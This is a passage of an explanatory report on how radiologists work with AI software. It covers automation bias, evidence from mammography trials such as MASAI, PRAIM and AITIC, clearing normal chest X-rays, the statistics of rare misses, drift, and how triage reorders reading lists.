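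If the software removes 6,000 of 10,000 women from the radiologists' reading list, including 2 of the 60 with cancer, the share with cancer among those left rises from 0.6% to almost 1.5%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that such a change could shift radiologists' judgement without their knowing.

Experiments are poorly suited to measuring inattention because researchers fill their test sets with abnormal cases to avoid paying readers to read thousands of normal ones. A reader who finds half of the software's misses in a test might therefore find a smaller share in a list where misses are extremely rare.

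### Lung clots in ordinary practice

In clinical practice, readers work with real patients and have years to learn how a product behaves. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism that 389 radiologists read as a large health system introduced a triage product. The software moved flagged scans to the top of the list and showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspected clot. Unflagged scans kept their place and got a grey marker.

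Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned which flags to believe or simply stopped questioning them.

The radiologists rejected 30 of every 100 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. How much of that change was learning depends on how many flags were false, which is unknown because the study's diagnoses came from the radiologists' own reports, with no independent check on each scan. If 15 of every 100 flags were false, the radiologists wrongly rejected at least 15 in the first year and accepted at least 3 false ones in the second, so most of the change could be learning. If 25 were false, they accepted at least 13 false flags in the second year.

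The unflagged scans give more support to the view that readers can act as a safeguard. Radiologists disagreed with 2% to 3% of the negative results, and this rate did not fall over the years. If they had gradually stopped searching scans with a grey marker, they would probably have reported fewer clots that the software missed. The figure does not measure how many clots both missed. These patients also had symptoms that made a doctor suspect a clot, so their radiologists had more reason to search than someone reading thousands of routine mammograms.

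The study also confirms that a disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who did so for 8% of the alerts and among those who did so for 45%. The 8% group may have been bypassing the software and the 45% group checking it closely, but a hospital that counted only disagreements could not tell them apart.

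The average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. That rules out disastrous harm, but death rates are an insensitive measure of missed clots, and other aspects of care may have changed over the same period. Follow-up scans also don't show whether the radiologist or the software was correct. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite the software's negative result and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

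### Hiding or deleting the software's result

If readers anchor on the software's result, a hospital could have them judge the image before they see that result. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's results with the image. The other eight entered a provisional reading before seeing the results, and could then revise it.

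| | Results shown at once | Results shown after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software's flags | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the software was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

*For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Judging first seems to have protected readers slightly against wrong results, but it also made them less likely to benefit from right ones. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those where they had first disagreed with the software. They mostly kept their own opinion rather than carefully weighing the software's. The software alone was 94% accurate, so both groups would have done better to accept its results without looking at the X-rays.

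The differences are small and the experiment had few participants, so it cannot show which order is more accurate overall. Seeing the result first made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined them more carefully. The second order did not take noticeably longer, which removes one practical objection to it.

Whether a reader should judge an image before or after seeing the software's result depends on her job. If she is there to catch the software's errors, she should judge first, so that the software doesn't influence her opinion. The safety-net alert in the PRAIM study uses this order. But if radiologists reject such alerts as readily as the veterinary radiologists kept their provisional readings, many of the cancers the alerts flag will still go undiagnosed.

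Another proposal is to delete the software's result if the reader rejects it. In a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) told radiologists in one condition that the hospital would keep the software's result in the patient's file, and in another that it would delete the result if the radiologist disagreed. Wrong results influenced radiologists less when they expected the hospital to delete any result they rejected. A likely reason is that a stored result could embarrass a radiologist later, especially in court, if she overruled it and the patient turned out to have cancer.

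The experiment also tested drawing a box around the suspicious area, which Watts says improved radiologists' performance even when the software was wrong. He suggests that the box turns a vague warning into a question that a radiologist can answer: is this spot a tumour? The finding compares wrong results with and without a box, so it does not mean that a wrong mark is better than no software. A box also cannot help when the software misses a cancer.

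The monitoring described in earlier sections needs a record of disagreements, so deleting rejected results would conflict with it. A hospital could keep that record in a quality file separate from the patient's, but radiologists might worry about that file too. Bernstein and colleagues' result therefore supports deletion only in the form they tested.

### Loss of skill

Readers who use the software might also get worse at working without it. Direct evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

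Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. As Sánchez recounts, they compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

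The researchers did not randomise patients or doctors. Patients examined without the software after it arrived may have differed from earlier patients, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they recorded. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which they could perhaps break quickly. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that had measured loss of skill directly, so no one has properly replicated or refuted the result. It is unknown whether radiologists lose skill in the same way.

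Despite the Polish result, patients may be better off when the software is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, the software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A gain of that size would outweigh the loss as long as the software kept working, but the loss would matter once it stopped. A screening programme whose stop rule returns every image to human readers assumes that those readers are as good as they were before the software arrived. It could check this each year by giving them test sets to read without the software.

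### When a reader improves on the software

If a hospital's software is accurate enough to work alone, a reader using it should get better results than the software would alone, not just better results than she would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

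The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
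| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments differed so widely that the averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular reading room.

Simple arithmetic points the same way. A reader with the final say finds more cancers than the software alone only if

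cancers the software missed × share she finds > cancers it flagged × share she rejects.

In the earlier example, the software flagged 50 of the 60 cancers and missed 10. If the reader finds 39% of the missed cancers, she adds about 4, so she can wrongly reject up to 7.8% of the flagged ones before she loses more cancers than she adds. If better software missed only 3 of the 60, she would add about 1 and could reject no more than 2% of the flagged ones. As software improves, the reader has fewer missed cancers to find and more flagged ones she could wrongly reject. She may still be useful for dismissing false alarms, which this comparison leaves out.

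*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in newer evidence. The researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, as Rajpurkar and Topol recommend for radiology, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused this.

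Specialist software now often outperforms human readers on mammograms. Kelly and colleagues also compared Google's software with the first human reader, using the same past British mammograms on which they had simulated a second reader. When they counted cancers found up to 39 months later, the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the readers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%, which means about 9 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. However, this comparison was with one reader, not with the joint result of two readers and an arbiter.

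Other comparisons also found that software matched or outperformed readers. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* cites a test against 552 readers in which a commercial product had an AUC of about 0.93 and the readers 0.88, a difference that chance could explain. In a study of about 89,000 screened women, the software had an AUC of 0.80 and radiologists 0.74. But readers still do better on some tasks. In Geneva, the residents missed far fewer bleeds than the triage software, so it would be unwise for a hospital there to let the software decide alone.

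Software assistance has had mixed results even within cancer imaging. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a study in which 61 readers from 17 countries judged 360 prostate MRI examinations. With software, they found more cancers (sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8%) and raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%). By contrast, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of a layered form of mammography, found no significant improvement with software for junior or senior radiologists.

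The information the software gives the reader may explain some of this variation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People working with the more informative systems were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate products should therefore ask how often each one is wrong when it reports certainty.

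Another possibility is for the radiologist to support the software. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI system each became more accurate with the other's support, and the best results came from the AI system that used a radiologist's opinion. A person contributes to every result in that arrangement but does not make the final decision, so it would not satisfy those who want a clinician to be able to change each result.

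Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to calculate who should decide each case. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best policy sent most patients either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who could not see its estimate. Even when the researchers weighted missed diagnoses very heavily, the policy involved radiologists in only 51% of cases. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, it would have sent many more patients to a radiologist who could see the estimate. Rajpurkar was one of the researchers, so this calculation is not independent support for his proposal for separate roles.

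General-purpose language models have done well on written cases. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them, which is the same problem that Agarwal and colleagues found. The trial cannot show how current general models compare with radiologists, because GPT-4 is several generations old and the trial did not involve reading images.

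Combining the judgments of doctors and software can work better if neither has to weigh the other's advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The doctors and models made different errors, which tended to cancel out. Screening can get the same benefit by using software as a second reader, provided that the person who settles disagreements does not automatically side with either the human reader or the software.

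## What is missed when fewer people look at each image

When software acts as the second reader, one person still judges every image. Whether a service can safely remove more readers depends on what those readers would have found. A large randomised trial has tested using one reader instead of two for most mammograms. The evidence on leaving images unread is weaker, because people still read the images in those studies and researchers calculated what would have happened if they hadn't.

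### From two readers to one

In one group of the Swedish MASAI trial, all but the highest-scoring mammograms went to a single radiologist. Sánchez reports that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in this group than in the group with ordinary double reading. Gommers and colleagues then counted the interval cancers that appeared over two years.

| | Software with one or two readers | Double reading |
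|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the new system non-inferior if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system narrowly met this criterion. The true effect could range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would mean roughly 3 extra interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

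Headlines reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers instead. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) credits the software with the reduction. Lund University, which ran the trial, does the same in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the reduction clinically relevant. The software group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but if the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about four times in ten. Chance could also explain why fewer of the interval cancers in that group were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59).

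The difference in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance, but it needs careful interpretation. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with tumours, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding a cancer earlier may save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but leads to unnecessary treatment if it is harmless. Sánchez points out that MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, plans to study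 the next screening round.

MASAI removed readings and also gave the remaining readers the software's marks, so its results cannot show how a single reader would have done without the marks. According to ecancer, the trial used one product and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

Other studies found similar results for detection. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In Denmark, AI-assisted screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women with a third less reading. These detection figures cover only cancers found at screening, not those that surfaced later.

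### A "normal" label that readers can ignore

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram when the software provided "normal" labels and safety-net alerts. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that, among the 461,818 women screened, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it.

These figures depend on a statistical correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose which viewer to use. Some read all the mammograms labelled normal in the software's viewer, then switched back to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the new one could not at first enlarge all four images together. This left a larger share of the cancers in the group without software and made the software look worse than it was. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

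Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on the software's label and the pair of radiologists who read them. This roughly doubled the difference in detection. As a check, they analysed a placebo intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%, although the uncertainty ranged from −9.9% to +11.6%. The corrected result is plausible, but MASAI's groups were comparable without a model. More than half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and some of these would never have become dangerous.

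PRAIM is more useful as a record of the cancers radiologists find in mammograms that software has labelled normal. The software gave that label to 262,055 mammograms, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or 1.7 per 10,000. They found 1.3 per 10,000 when at least one radiologist used the software's viewer and 2.3 when neither did. This gap could be due to chance or to differences between the two groups, which radiologists' choices had created. Automation bias would also produce such a gap. Radiologists using the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label. If the label led them to overlook cancers they would otherwise have caught, the count of 45 is too low.

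The alerts had the opposite effect. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

### Mammograms that no radiologist would have read

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read and would have recalled 15% fewer women than the group without software. They would still have found 16.7% more cancers than that group, compared with 17.6% more when every mammogram was read.

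The Spanish AITIC trial, published in March 2026, comes closer to testing software that clears mammograms without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that researchers in Córdoba applied two reading strategies to each of 31,301 women as they came for screening. In one, two radiologists read the mammogram without software. In the other, the software classified mammograms it scored from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

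| | Double reading | Software clears scores 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The strategy with clearing found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading missed, but missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those 24 were among the 19,917 mammograms the software classified as normal. Radiologists still found those 11 because every woman also had an ordinary double reading. Recall rose by 14.8% in relative terms, well above the researchers' 5% limit, so the strategy failed the recall test, although AuntMinnie reported that it had passed.

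AITIC's total was higher even though clearing mammograms missed some cancers. The extra cancers came from mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help, just as PRAIM's gain came largely from alerts. A programme could keep that help and still have people read the low-scoring mammograms. Clearing alone saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that two unaided radiologists had found, or about 3,600 readings saved per cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the radiologists would do with the time.

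Those 11 cancers were 5.6% of all that double reading found. In the 2026 simulation from BreastScreen Norway, which Yao and Chae summarise, the share was 2.7%, with about 70% less reading. Older software missed a larger share. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, a 2019 feasibility study, tested clearing on 2,652 examinations and found that it cut reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers.

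The Norwegian 2.7% leaves out interval cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) includes them, in an earlier sample to which researchers had added many extra cancers. The software gave scores of 1 to 7 to 26 of the 949 cancers found at screening, also 2.7%, but to 109 of the 305 interval cancers, or 36%. Clearing those 109 women's images would not have changed what screening found, because it had not found their cancers anyway, and some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time. The 2.7% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of screen-detected cancers that would be lost by clearing low-scoring images, but a poor guide to how safe a woman with a low score is.

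### What MASAI and PRAIM can say about clearing

Radiologists read every mammogram in both MASAI and PRAIM. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that MASAI "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

Going from one reader to none can also increase missed cancers by more than going from two to one. Suppose the low-scoring mammograms in a programme contain 12 cancers, and each reader independently finds half of them. Two readers together find 9, one reader finds 6, and without a reader none are found. Going from two readers to one therefore misses 3 more cancers, and going from one to none misses another 6. A trial could show that missing the 3 is tolerable without showing whether missing the other 6 is.

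The two studies can still help to estimate that second loss. PRAIM's 45 cancers are one estimate. MASAI may provide another, because Lång's team is running the software on the mammograms of women in the double-reading group, Allegretto reports. This will show how many cancers two unaided radiologists found in images with low scores. If the number is very small, it would justify a trial in which some mammograms go unread, but it would not replace that trial, because radiologists may read differently once the software has taken most of the normal mammograms off their lists.

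### Normal chest X-rays

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of software that could clear chest X-rays. A commercial product ran for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites without affecting care. It labelled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed and identified 31 clinically significant misses.

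Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, based on 31 misses among all 63,083 X-rays. The software called most of these X-rays abnormal, so a radiologist would have read them anyway. Among the X-rays that a hospital might have cleared, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Neither figure would include any lesion that both the software and the radiologist overlooked, because the experts reviewed only disagreements.

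The choice of threshold has a large effect. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested another product on 1,670 past X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists had sorted the X-rays by how serious the findings were.

| Threshold | Labelled normal | With clinically relevant findings | With urgent findings | With critical findings |
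|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 314 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Manufacturer's default | 753 | 81 | 28 | 0 |

At the default threshold, the software would have cleared 2.4 times as many X-rays as at the cautious one, and those X-rays would have included seven times as many urgent findings. The manufacturer had chosen the default threshold for detecting abnormalities, not for clearing X-rays.

Three of the four urgent findings missed at the cautious threshold were minor or doubtful. One was a small spot that CT scans showed to be a lymph node. The fourth was a CT-confirmed mass at the root of the lung. The product scores ten kinds of abnormality, and Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that it missed the mass because it checks only the upper part of the central chest for widening. Adjusting the threshold cannot reliably fix a miss like this, because the software may give a low score to any disease it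 was never trained to find.

In Danish studies, radiologists missed more abnormal X-rays than the software did. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes the 2023 test of ChestLink on past X-rays. The software identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the original reports identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. The wide gap for abnormalities in general may partly reflect choice, since a radiologist can leave a harmless or long-known finding out of a report. Because ChestLink was cautious, it cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays, according to Schalekamp and colleagues.

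RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a second Danish study, which compared how serious the mistakes were. It used past X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. The researchers set a different product to miss 158 abnormal X-rays, the same number the radiologists had missed. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing who had made it. The software's mistakes were more serious on average, and the lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can report X-rays alone. At stricter thresholds, the software missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists had and still cleared between a quarter and a half of the X-rays without significant findings.

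Even a correct "normal" label can mislead. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing. A radiologist who knows the history can recommend one. Nash and colleagues also point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. Only some studies count harmless age-related changes as normal, and an X-ray that is unremarkable after an operation would be worrying in a healthy young adult. Two products that clear "normal" X-rays may therefore clear quite different patients.

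### Why rare misses are hard to count

If software misses a serious finding in a fraction *p* of the patients it clears, the chance that *n* cleared patients include no miss at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is 3 in 10,000 and *n* is 10,000, the chance of finding no misses is about 5%. A service that clears 10,000 patients, follows them all up and finds no misses can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3 in 10,000. More generally, the 95% upper limit after zero misses is about 3 divided by the number of patients.

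Even good software will often fail a standard that allows no misses. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, a service that cleared 10,000 patients would have a 63% chance of at least one miss, and it would then need more patients to show that the rate was below 3 in 10,000. With 30,000 patients, it could allow up to three misses, but it would have only about a two-in-three chance of staying within that limit.

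The studies of clearing differ greatly in how precisely they measure the miss rate. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from each study's counts.

| Study | How the researchers collected the results | Labelled normal | Missed findings | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Prospectively, with all images read | 262,055 | 45 cancers | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.3) |
| AITIC | Prospectively, with all images read | 19,917 | 11 cancers | 5.5 (2.8 to 9.9) |
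| NHS chest X-rays | Prospectively, with software running silently | 12,422 | 31 significant findings | 25 (17 to 35) |
| Dutch chest X-rays, cautious threshold | From past images | 314 | 4 urgent findings | 127 (35 to 320) |

The mammography and chest X-ray rates are not directly comparable, because abnormalities are far more common on chest X-rays and the researchers counted different things. The researchers knew about the misses because a person had read every image in all four studies. If software cleared images in routine use, nobody would read those images, and the service would depend on later diagnoses to find misses.

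The hospital may never learn of the later diagnoses that would reveal a miss. Someone with a missed pneumonia may recover or go to another hospital, and a missed lung tumour may take years to cause symptoms. If the hospital lost touch with half of its 10,000 cleared patients, finding no misses among the other 5,000 would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3. Breast-screening programmes can often match their records against a cancer registry and invite women back after a couple of years, whereas chest X-ray patients are not routinely invited back.

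Even with perfect follow-up, a screening programme would struggle to tell which cancers it missed because of clearing. Some women with low scores develop interval cancers even when two radiologists have read their mammograms. If the 36% in the Norwegian sample applied to MASAI's double-reading group, and low scores made up 70% of all mammograms, about 9 in every 10,000 women with low scores would develop interval cancers. Cancers missed because of clearing would add to that number.

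If clearing added 5.5 missed cancers per 10,000, as AITIC suggests, and all of them were found within two years, a randomised trial would need about 170,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. MASAI, by comparison, had 106,000. With PRAIM's lower figure of 1.7, a trial would need around 1.5 million women, which only a large national programme could recruit. In practice, both trials would have to be larger still, because some of the missed cancers would be found at the next screening round rather than before it. A trial of ordinary size could rule out a large increase in missed cancers, but not one as small as PRAIM suggests.

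AITIC could not answer this question through follow-up. When the software cleared a woman but the radiologists saw cancer, they recalled her, so her cancer could not later appear as an interval cancer.

### Drift and differences between patients

A miss rate also applies only to the software and equipment that produced it. PRAIM's manufacturer updated the underlying models three times during the study, so the rate of 1.7 per 10,000 is an average over several versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version, 1.7, which MASAI and AITIC used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

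In a system like MASAI's, where only mammograms with the top score get a second reader, that update would halve the share of these cancers whose mammograms only one radiologist reads, from 12.9% to 6.5%. This is an improvement, but it means that MASAI tested a version hospitals may no longer be using. If a programme waited two years for interval cancers after every update, its results would always lag behind the software in use. It could instead run each new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes before switching, which would catch a faulty update but not a later change in scanners or patients.

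Kelly and colleagues noticed that second problem in London because the software was producing too many alarms. Drift towards too few alarms is more dangerous for a service that clears images, and it is harder to notice. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Gefter, a specialist, says he thinks software identifies normal chest X-rays well, but that autonomous software would need reliable, continuous, real-time detection of drift, and that this does not yet exist. Vara is trying to provide such detection by monitoring individual screening sites.

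Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' reports with later opinions, and Nash and colleagues note that this check disappears when no radiologist writes a report. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. At the NHS miss rate of 1 in 400, a sample of 1,000 would contain an average of 2.5 significant misses. If the rate doubled, the average would be five, but about one sample in nine would contain five or more even at the original rate. The five NHS sites together would have cleared only about 1,000 X-rays a month, so radiologists would have to read nearly all of them to check quickly whether the rate had doubled. A smaller sample would still have some value because it would keep radiologists looking at normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal ones will lose their sense of what a normal one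 looks like.

Software can also perform acceptably on average but badly for a particular group of patients. The breast-screening results are fairly reassuring. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups and levels of breast density, but the trial did not record race or ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences in performance between demographic groups on past British mammograms. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software was less sensitive in patients from ethnic minorities.

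These comparisons also measure accuracy over all images, so a group could do well on them and still have more than its share of the cancers that the software clears. AITIC found such an imbalance between types of image. Nine of its 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis (layered) examinations, although these made up less than half of the total. This is about 10 misses per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 2 per 10,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. Eleven cases are too few to be sure of the size of the difference, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis should not rely on the combined rate.

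The sample-size calculation applies to each group separately. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened, a programme would need 10,000 cleared women from that group, with no misses among them, to show that the group's miss rate is below 3 in 10,000. That would require about 200,000 cleared women overall.

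## What reordering the reading list does to patients who are not flagged

When software moves one patient's image up the reading list, the patients it passes wait longer, because a radiologist can read only one image at a time. The software determines who waits longer, and usually no clinician reviews that decision for the individual patient. Reordering still usually counts as mere assistance, because a radiologist eventually reads every image.

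### A queue with one reader

Suppose images arrive at random for a single radiologist. She needs ten minutes for each on average, though some take much longer, and she is busy 80% of the time. If she reads the images in order of arrival, they wait 40 minutes on average. Software now flags some of them. She finishes the image she has open, then reads any flagged images before the others.

Write *S* for the average reading time, *ρ* for the share of time she is busy and *f* for the share of images that the software flags. The average waits are

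- in order of arrival: *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*);
- for flagged images: *ρS* / (1 − *fρ*);
- for unflagged images: *ρS* / [(1 − *fρ*)(1 − *ρ*)].

The term *ρS*, here 8 minutes, is the average time she still needs to finish whatever is on her screen when a new image arrives. A flagged image waits for her to finish that and any flagged images ahead of it. An unflagged image waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged images that arrive while it is waiting.

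| Share flagged | Flagged images wait | Unflagged images wait | Average of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 10% | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 30% | 10.5 minutes | 52.6 minutes | 40 minutes |

Reordering the reading list doesn't change the average wait, because the radiologist works no faster than before. When the software flags one image in ten, each flagged patient's image is read about 31 minutes sooner and each of the others about 3.5 minutes later. This is a good trade if the flagged patient has a bleed in the brain and the others can wait.

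Some patients who are not flagged cannot wait, because the software misses some sick patients. Researchers at the FDA have studied this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* assumes that 10% of patients have the disease and that the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of about 89%. Among 100 patients, it would flag an average of 9.5 of the 10 with the disease and 9.9 of the 90 without it. More than half of the time saved would go to patients without the disease.

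In the queue above, flagged patients would wait 9.5 minutes and unflagged ones 47.3. The average wait for sick patients is

sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait,

which comes to 11.4 minutes. As a group they gain almost 29 minutes, or about 36 if the radiologist interrupts her reading for every flag. But one sick patient in 20 gets no flag and waits 7 minutes longer than before the hospital bought the software. A radiologist may also search that patient's image less carefully because it has no flag.

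False alarms cause most of this extra delay. If the software raised none, the patients it missed would wait only about 3 minutes longer than before. Flagged patients would gain little, with their wait falling from 9.5 to 8.7 minutes. A hospital that measures only how quickly radiologists open flagged images could therefore overlook most of the harm from a product that flags too many images.

### Urgent conditions without software

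Most triage products look for one condition, but a reading list contains many. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA's queueing work to hospitals with several products. By then, the agency had authorised more than 87 of them.

One of their examples involves three brain emergencies. Software looks for blocked large arteries and for subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering. No product looks for subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding in the space around the brain, although the example ranks it as more urgent than the subdural kind. Each scan takes 30 minutes to read, and the software's accuracy is the average for authorised products. With those figures and a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the formulas above give these waits:

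| Condition | Wait without software | Wait with software |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked large artery (software looks for it) | 120 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural haemorrhage (software looks for it) | 120 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage (no software) | 120 minutes | 140 minutes |

A real haemorrhage product would probably flag many subarachnoid bleeds too, so the table is not a forecast for those patients. It does show what happens to patients with an emergency that no product covers. A study that followed only patients with the first two conditions would report large time savings and no harm.

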